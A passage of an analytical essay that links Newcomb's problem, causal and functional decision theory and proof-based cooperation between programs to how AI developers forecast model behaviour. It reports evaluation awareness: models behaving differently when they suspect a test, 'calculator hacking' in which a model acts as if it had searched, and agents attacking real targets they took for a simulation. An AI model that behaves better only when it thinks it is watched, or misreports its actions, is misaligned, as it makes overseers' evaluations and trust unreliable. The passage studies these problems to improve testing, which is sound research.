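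The calculators are the weaker of these examples. On either interpretation, someone who sees 7336 on one of them knows what the other will show, and this is the dependence FDT needs. One reply to MacAskill turns this into a test, under which two processes count as equivalent if someone can find a translation between their inputs and outputs that the agent can use. Adding or removing a minus sign translates between the calculators, but nobody has found a usable translation between a brain and the economy. The test also excludes the box that always outputs "true", because its output would stay the same if the agent decided differently. It still needs a limit on how contrived a translation may be, to exclude those that someone can write only after seeing both outputs.

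Another reply is that other theories also need facts about computation. A functionalist such as Neal thinks the predictor's computer contains a mind because of what it computes. If there is no fact about what it computes, there is no fact about whether it contains a mind, and an agent can't sensibly ask whether it is that mind. MacAskill's objection therefore counts against the causal argument for one-boxing as well as against FDT.

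MacAskill also points out that a predictor needn't use anything like the agent's algorithm. It might rely on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing, though he thinks the appeal of one-boxing doesn't depend on how the predictor works. Abram Demski suggested accepting two-boxing in this case, which agrees with what Neal says about predictors that sort people into groups.

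He also objects that a gradual series of cases connects such correlations with real predictors, so FDT's advice must change abruptly somewhere in the series. But every theory that compares expected values changes its advice abruptly when a small difference changes which option has the highest expected value. An agent could also assign a probability to the dependence. Its expected payoffs would then change gradually along the series, though its choice would still change abruptly.

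Even with a perfect copy, FDT and the argument from self-location can give different advice. In MacAskill's example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and taking the right one costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it wrote in a note that it had predicted "right". MacAskill argues that FDT recommends taking the left box, because if the agent's algorithm returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there, and that this recommendation is absurd.

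A commenter asked what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, an agent who sees one knows it isn't the simulation, and the commenter thinks that a theory like FDT should then recommend the right box too. If the simulation also saw a bomb, an agent who follows CDT must work out c, its credence that it is the simulation. For an agent disposed to take the right box, c is one half, and saving $100 isn't worth an even chance of burning. An agent disposed to take the left box almost never sees a bomb in reality, so if it sees one, it can be nearly certain it is the simulation. Taking the left box then saves the real agent $100. Both dispositions are ratifiable for a causal decision theorist, while FDT requires the left box.

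### Arguments in place of simulations

If two agents predict each other by simulation, the first has to simulate the second, which is simulating the first, and so on endlessly. The agents can avoid this if each cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the other and copies its choice. The chain then ends after an average of 19 simulations, and the agent that ends it cooperates, so all the others do too. The drawback is that such an agent cooperates 5 percent of the time with one that always defects.

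The mathematician Andrew Critch prefers a different solution, in which the agents write arguments about each other. An argument can refer to another argument without containing it, which avoids the regress. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) had already introduced programs that read each other's source code and cooperate if they can prove the right things about it. These programs cooperate even when their code differs, and they never cooperate with a program that defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extended the approach to programs with limited time and memory. Both results use Löb's theorem, which concerns statements about their own provability.

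A lemma by James Payor gives a shorter proof. Write □x for "there is a proof of x", and put ⊢ before a statement that the proof system establishes. Payor's lemma is then

if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x

Suppose two programs, Ada and Bo, must decide whether to make the trade between the two civilisations. Let x be the statement that both of them trade. Each program follows the same rule: trade if you can prove that □x → x, and otherwise don't. That is, each trades if it can prove that if x is provable, then x is true. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, describes this as checking that the group is trustworthy. The programs use the same proof system and know each other's rules, and they reach x as follows.

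1. If x is true, then "if there is a proof of x, x is true" is also true, because its second half holds.
2. So if there is a proof of x, there is also a proof of □x → x.
3. By the programs' rules, if there is a proof of □x → x, both trade, which makes x true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □x → x.
5. Step 4 has just proved □x → x, so there is a proof of it.
6. By step 3, both programs trade.

The reasoning never assumes that either program will trade, so it is not circular, although it looks that way. Step 4 completes the proof that each program is searching for. Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) gives the corresponding result for three agents and counts about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem.

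If Bo is replaced with a program that never trades, x is false, so Ada could prove □x → x only by proving that x has no proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so this would amount to proving that the system is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Ada therefore finds no proof and doesn't trade, so Bo's replacement can't exploit Ada.

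Ada and Bo manage this because their rules are simple and each knows the other's. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) acknowledges a flaw in one of its designs, which works only if a program knows that its partner won't cooperate for reasons the program can't follow. People often cooperate for such reasons, and nobody could write a proof about a human partner.

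None of the six steps contains a chooser with evidence. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) describes this kind of reasoning with the phrase "I imagine you imagining me, and we’re done", and compares the imagined partner to the simulation in Newcomb's problem. But the imagined partner in such a proof is only a set of statements marked true or false. Ada has no reason to think it might be part of Bo's proof, so its c is zero. Replacing simulations with arguments greatly reduces the computation needed for the trade, but it also removes the causal decision theorist's reason to take part.

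A causal decision theorist may have a different reason to follow Ada's rule. If Bo will read Ada's code later, a programmer who gives Ada this rule causes Bo to trade. The two civilisations don't have this reason, because nothing the first does will affect the second.

### Contracts and doubts about them

Another proposal is that two large agents could trade through a contract much simpler than either of them. The contract is a small computation that both commit to following before they know its result. The result doesn't depend on who runs it, just as 23 + 17 is 40 whoever does the sum. Given that each of the two civilisations wants what the other can grow more easily, the result might be that each should grow whatever its own planet suits best. Neither would have to simulate the other's history or people. Laws and moral principles coordinate people in a similar way, since those who follow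 the same principle agree on one part of their behaviour and can differ in everything else.

A sceptic in the same discussion asked how anyone could know that a giant, messy agent would follow the contract instead of laughing at those who wasted resources on it. The defender replied that the contract doesn't require identifying a particular partner, only considering the class of possible partners and perhaps how many of them would follow it. This makes the forecast less detailed but no easier to check. Anyone can work out what the contract recommends, but whether a partner follows it depends on the rest of that partner, which stands to get four instead of three by breaking it.

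Ada can trade with Bo without simulating it perfectly, because Ada only needs to know Bo's rule. Some people doubt that anything short of a perfect simulation would be enough to trade with arbitrary partners, and they may well be right about a partner chosen at random from everything that might exist.

In *Universes Out of Sync*, Heinen (2022) argues against the blogger Scott Alexander's idea that artificial intelligences in separate universes could negotiate trades by simulating one another. Heinen reasons that a perfect simulation of a universe would be a real universe, and since real universes can't communicate, the machine running the simulation couldn't observe what happened in it. If the simulation were imperfect, small errors would grow until it no longer matched the original, and nobody could detect the mismatch.

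The first half of this argument is wrong because a simulation can be just like a separate universe without being separate. However faithful the simulation is, the machine running it can read its memory, because the simulation is part of the machine's own universe. The second half is right that histories are hard to follow for long. But a partner's rule may stay the same while the details of its history drift, and the rule may be all that matters for a single trade.

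Heinen argues that a simpler machine simulating a more complex one will fall behind it. Two equally powerful civilisations also can't both run complete simulations of each other in real time, because each simulation would have to include the other. This gives them a reason to rely on rules, proofs and contracts, none of which contains an agent that either side could turn out to be.

### What the trade requires of a causal reasoner

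An agent who follows CDT took one box in Newcomb's problem when c exceeded cost / (gain + cost). For the first civilisation, the cost of trading is the one forest it gives up if it is real. The gain is the three forests that the second civilisation will grow if the agent is the model and chooses to trade. It should therefore trade only if

c > 1 / (3 + 1) = 1/4

compared with 1/1001 for the usual sums in Newcomb's problem. As before, this assumes that the model wants what the real agent wants.

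If the second civilisation runs one complete simulation of the first's deliberation and acts on the result, c is one half, and trading has a causal advantage of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 forest. But if c is only 0.005, which was enough for one-boxing, the chance that the agent is the model contributes an expected gain of 0.005 × 3 = 0.015 forests, while the chance that it is real contributes an expected loss of 0.995 × 1 = 0.995 forests.

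The next table shows how likely a complete simulation has to be before a thirder or a halfer who follows CDT should cooperate.

| | Newcomb's problem | Trade that costs 1 and gains 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence c must exceed | 1/1001 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a simulation, for a thirder | 0.1% | 33.3% |
| Chance of a simulation, for a halfer | 0.2% | 50% |
| Accuracy R needed by EDT | 0.5005 | 0.667 |

Doubts about the partner also matter more here than in Newcomb's problem. Let q be the probability that the partner exists and will act on its forecast, given that the agent is the model. If c is one half, q has to exceed one third, compared with only one in a thousand in Newcomb's problem.

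Coarse-grained models rarely satisfy these conditions. If the second civilisation runs the first's reasoning on a short summary of what the first sees, c is zero on the view that all of an agent's evidence counts, but may be one half on the view that only beliefs count. An agent who averages the two needs more than 50 percent confidence in the second view to trade, whereas 0.2 percent was enough to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the second civilisation has only a fitted table, a figure for civilisations of this type or a proof about the first's decision rule, the first can rule out being in the model and should grow its own forests. An agent who follows FDT may still trade because of the proof.

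Better terms lower the threshold. If the gain were 1,000 times the cost, c would again have to exceed only 1/1001, but for both sides to get such terms, each would have to be 1,000 times better at producing what the other wants. Having many partners can also help. Critch suggests that an agent should look for norms that many civilisations would reward, instead of bargaining with one at a time. Suppose N civilisations each have a probability P of simulating the agent, and each would grow three forests in return for the same act. For a thirder, c is then NP / (1 + NP), which exceeds 1/4 when NP is above one third. With 1,000 such partners, P has to exceed only one in 3,000. A civilisation counts towards N only if it would run the agent's deliberation with the evidence the agent has, so if all 1,000 merely proved something about the agent's decision rule, c would be zero.

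## AI systems that predict other AI systems

Neal restricts the standard Newcomb problem to human participants and thinks each should probably play only once. A computer program can play any number of times. Its owner can copy it exactly, give the copy any input, and wipe the copy's memory before the next run.

Language models also have less information to go on than people do. A model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set by training, normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. Any other information it has is in its *context window*, the material it can currently read, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any tools it has used. A second run with the same weights and the same text therefore has all the information the first one has. If a language model has evidence at all, the two runs share all of it, and the causal argument for one-boxing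 requires that it has some.

### Copies that can disagree

A language model usually computes a probability for each possible next word and then picks one at random. Suppose a model would take one box with probability 0.9. Two runs on the same text make the same choice with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

so the runs share all their evidence but don't always match. More runs don't remove the mismatch. A predictor that runs the model 1,000 times will know the probability to within about two percentage points. But its best forecast for any single choice is still "one box", which is right 90 percent of the time and wrong whenever the model takes both. The randomness disappears if the operator makes the model always pick its most probable word, though rounding differences between computers can still occasionally change an answer.

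If the model answers in one word, the predictor can read the probability of each answer from the last step of the run, such as 0.9 for "one" and 0.1 for "both", without sampling an answer. This doesn't work for a model that reasons at length before it answers, because the final probabilities depend on the reasoning it writes, and there are far too many possible lines of reasoning to sum over.

Cooper and colleagues ask how CDT should treat a predictor that reads probabilities from an agent's code. One approach is to have the agent give some credence to being the run that the predictor examines, and assume that its decision there feeds directly into the dependence function, which turns the agent's probabilities into the predictor's. They test this on a harsher version of the game in which an agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes. If the agent takes an option with probability x, the predictor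 forecasts that option with probability x⁴. When it makes a forecast, it places the $3 as before. Otherwise, it concludes that the agent is randomising and leaves both boxes empty.

An agent that pays with probability p can expect almost exactly

−p + 1.5 × p × (1 − p)⁴

which is highest, at about one cent, when p is about 0.046. The predictor then usually forecasts that the agent will take neither box, and the rare purchase has an even chance of winning $3. The best policy also favours one box slightly, for a gain far too small to notice, and picks it in 79 percent of purchases.

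Suppose the agent favours box 1. If it is real, it does better to take box 2, because the predictor is more likely to have put the money there. If it is the run the predictor examines, it also does better to choose box 2, because the predictor will then put the money in box 1, which the real agent favours. So CDT tells the agent to take box 2 with certainty, and the best policy isn't ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues find the approach unpromising because they can reproduce the same predictor with four simulations and a rule that all four must agree. Each simulated agent then controls only one choice out of four, and the best policy is ratifiable again.

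When a predictor reads a model's answer probabilities, it is also unclear what an agent in that run could cause. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box whenever the probability of one-boxing is above one half. It never samples an answer, so nothing in its run takes one box or two. An agent that controls only which answer is sampled has no causal influence on this forecast, even if the run includes all the agent's evidence.

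### A whole model in invented surroundings

Before releasing a model, developers want to know how often it will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts this by running the new model on old conversations. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the researchers apply the same check to real conversations with the new model.

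The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84 percent of the time. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

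To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test set-up and the real one. With an exact set-up, using the older model's conversations would have put no forecast off by more than a factor of about 2.5. This is a little surprising, because the older model wrote the earlier replies attributed to the new one, so the new model starts with someone else's past, as Dr. Evil's duplicate does.

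A chat can be simulated with little beyond the conversation itself, but a model that writes software may use tools hundreds of times, and the results depend on files and servers outside the conversation. Running an untested model on live systems could cause the damage developers are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore have a second language model invent the tool results as they are needed, much as Bostrom's simulators would fill in surroundings on demand. This second model can consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and network services it can read but not change.

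They then showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and an invented one and asked which was real. It chose the invented one 11.6 percent of the time when the inventing model had none of these aids and 49.5 percent when it had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-5.5, the model working in the invented surroundings. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that surroundings that seem realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

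Other developers leave out more of the agent's environment in their tests. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes testing customer-service agents with invented results in place of any tool that keeps records or changes something. Tools that only look things up may stay connected. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, but the tests can't reveal delays, lasting records or side effects.

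The predictor in these cases contains a complete run of the agent, with its actual weights and a text of the kind it will meet. This run comes closer to sharing the agent's evidence than any simulation of a human being is likely to. The text comes from an old conversation, so the new model will hardly ever meet the same text in real use. But the model has no information about which conversations have already taken place, so it can't use this difference to work out whether it is in the predictor's run or in real use.

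Each test run has only a small influence on the forecast. Suppose that in each real conversation, a hospital receives the *gain* multiplied by the share of test runs that cooperated, and loses the *cost* if the model cooperates. The numbers of test runs and real conversations then cancel out, as the number of copies did when one run filled many boxes. A model that assigns equal probability to being each run, test or real, and aims to benefit the hospital should cooperate whenever the gain exceeds the cost. A decision to release a model is different because it may depend on whether a rate crosses some limit, in which case one reply will rarely change the decision.

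### How often models write that they are in a test

Developers call it *evaluation awareness* when a model notices that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues measured it by having fresh copies of GPT-5.2 read finished transcripts and judge whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test and for reasoning about how someone would oversee or grade it.

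Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compares six models' behavior in a test and in real use. The test measured whether an agent respects a warning it encounters while working, and the real cases came from records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports how often these models wrote that they were being tested. *SayDo* (2026) reports similar counts for models that control robots in a simulated workplace.

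*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic also examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during behavioural tests. The company counted transcripts in which the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and this was connected to a choice it made.

| Measured by | What they counted | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|---|
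| Williams and colleagues | A fresh copy judges the transcript to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Williams and colleagues | Reasoning states that it is a test (alignment tests) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Williams and colleagues | Reasoning about oversight or grading (alignment tests) | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Hsu and Arnesen | Reasoning states that it is a test | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |
| *SayDo* | Reasoning suspects a test, model answers once | 19% | Not given |
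| *SayDo* | Reasoning suspects a test, model acts and sees the results | 6% | Not given |
| Anthropic, reported by cheema | Internal signs connected to a choice | 43% | Not given |

The first row shows how easily GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked. Its judgements relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The second row shows how much less often it mentions whether it is being tested unprompted. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations instead of ordinary tests, all three of their measures came within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

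The robot figures come mostly from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models' output rarely mentioned that their surroundings were simulated, even though the camera images didn't look like photographs. Anthropic's figure of 43 percent is higher than the 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

A model's written remarks are an unreliable measure of its evaluation awareness. Anthropic describes this awareness in Mythos 5, an earlier model, as "not always verbalized", and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also warns against relying on how often models mention it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore examine both whether models can tell a test from real use and how inclined they are to do so. In their tests, a model plays a research assistant at an AI company.

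### What the remarks show about location

"This is a test" is normally a statement about the kind of task, and a student in an exam can say it without doubting who or where she is. To have the self-locating belief that the causal argument requires, a model would have to recognise that test runs and real runs may look the same to it, that it could be in either, and that its choice in a test may affect what happens outside. None of the measurements in the table counts this reasoning separately. Such a remark may also just repeat the way people write about AI tests.

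Models are only roughly accurate when they judge whether they are in a test or in real use. When a model writes during real use that it is being tested, it is usually wrong, although some users are testing it informally. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* discusses agents that attacked real targets on the internet and sometimes appeared to take them for part of a simulation. Models also complete many tests without saying that they might be in one.

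The figures for GPT-5.2 show how much such a judgement could tell a model. Suppose half of all its runs are tests. If the tests are ordinary ones, which fresh copies recognise at least 98.9 percent of the time, a run that looks real has at most this chance of being a test:

0.011 / (0.011 + 0.946) = 0.011

This is small, but more than ten times the 1/1001 that Newcomb's problem requires. If the tests are replayed conversations, copies recognise at most about 14 percent of them, and a run that looks real still has about a 48 percent chance of being a test. Realistic surroundings therefore barely reduce the model's uncertainty. The fresh copies also had an advantage over a model that is still deciding what to write, because they read the whole transcript, including the reply.

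Recognising a test makes a forecast wrong only if the model then acts differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on this as mixed. Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, with gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. Telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change how often it succeeded, but telling it what the test measured did. A false description of what the test measured shifted the model's behaviour in the opposite direction from a true one.

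A model succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, presumably because it took the warning for one of these instructions. Because the model's belief about the purpose of the test affected its success, a test run in which it forms such a belief will be a poor guide to a real run in which it doesn't, just as a summary that left out scratches was a poor guide to an agent that looked for them.

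Newer models may also respond to the mere fact that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the rate at which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Using the runs with the line to forecast Fable 5.2's rate without it would have given a figure about five times too low. peralice calls these results very tentative, and the line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the results don't clearly contradict Hsu and Arnesen.

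### Predicting one model with another

A predictor can use an older model's record instead of running the agent. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that it would misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2. The rates below are cases per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5.4 in real use | Forecast from running GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
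| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 24.9 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, running the new model was no better on average than copying the old rates. But it gave the closer forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The old rates work like the percentage that Neal's predictor keeps for each group. They can predict the new model's behaviour because related models tend to behave alike, but they include no runs of the new model, and its choices can't affect them.

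A small model that imitates a large one is a harder case. Engineers train the small model on the large model's answers to many questions until it gives similar ones, usually to save computing power. A predictor can then forecast the large model's answer to a new question by putting the same question to the small model. Unlike a digital twin of a person, the small model can receive exactly the same input as the agent it predicts.

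If a model's only evidence were the text it received, the large model couldn't rule out being the imitator. It also couldn't rule out being any other model that had received the same question, including one that would answer quite differently. That set of candidates is too broad, because a model's evidence also depends on what it can learn from the text. A large model may detect a contradiction between two tool results that a small imitator misses, and the contradiction is then part of only the large model's evidence.

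Suppose the large model tries to use this by working through a long proof. It finds that it can follow every step and concludes that it isn't the imitator. An imitator trained on the large model's answers may also write that it has followed every step, whether or not it has. This is another form of the case where the summary includes "you see fine detail". The difference is that someone who thinks only beliefs count as evidence would first have to show that the imitator's sentence expresses a belief.

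A predictor can also ask one language model, in words, what another would do. The forecasting model then receives a question about another model's answer, so the predicted model can rule out being the forecasting model as easily as a woman can rule out being her digital twin. Asking a model to predict itself is an intermediate case, because the forecasting model has the same weights as the predicted model but receives different text.

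In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on examples of the first one's answers. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it used information about itself that the examples didn't contain. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones. One possible explanation is that the model works out part of the answer it would give and then reports on it, in which case the forecast would contain part of the agent's decision process. A more mundane explanation is that the same tendencies influence both the answer and the prediction.

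On either explanation, a model predicting its own choice in Newcomb's problem reads a prompt like "What would you do if you faced two boxes?", while a model making the choice reads "You face two boxes". The model making the choice can therefore tell from its prompt that it isn't making the prediction. An agent that follows FDT may still one-box, because the same weights may apply the same decision rule in both runs. CDT doesn't give an agent this reason to one-box.

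### An agent that can work out the forecast

Programs that can read each other's code can predict each other without running each other, and can even cooperate by each proving that the other will cooperate. Language models are harder to predict this way, because one can seldom tell what a model will choose from its weights without running it. But a model can write a short program to act for it, and another model can read that program.

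Reading an agent's code creates a new difficulty when the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Suppose the agent can trace every step the predictor takes. It works out the forecast, treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed, and takes both boxes because this adds $1,000. The predictor is too weak to run the agent, but it can prove from the agent's code that the agent will do this whatever the forecast is. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. Decision theorists call this problem "agent simulates predictor".

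An agent with less computing power can do better if it knows more about the predictor's reasoning. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box, and has time to check everything the agent does. The agent can't trace the predictor's search, but it knows whatever the predictor proves is true. The agent makes the choice for which it can prove the highest payoff.

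1. If the predictor proves that the agent takes one box, then the agent takes one box, because the predictor proves only true things.
2. If the agent takes one box, the predictor can prove it by writing out the agent's calculation step by step.
3. So the agent takes one box exactly when the predictor fills the opaque box.
4. Taking one box is therefore worth $1,000,000, and the agent can't prove that any choice is worth more.

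The agent takes one box and finds the million. It never considers whether it is in the predictor's model, but in this version it might be. Writing out every step of a calculation in a proof is very close to running the calculation, so a functionalist might count the proof as a second chooser with the same evidence. In the first version, the predictor's short proof skips the agent's steps, and only the agent can simulate anyone.
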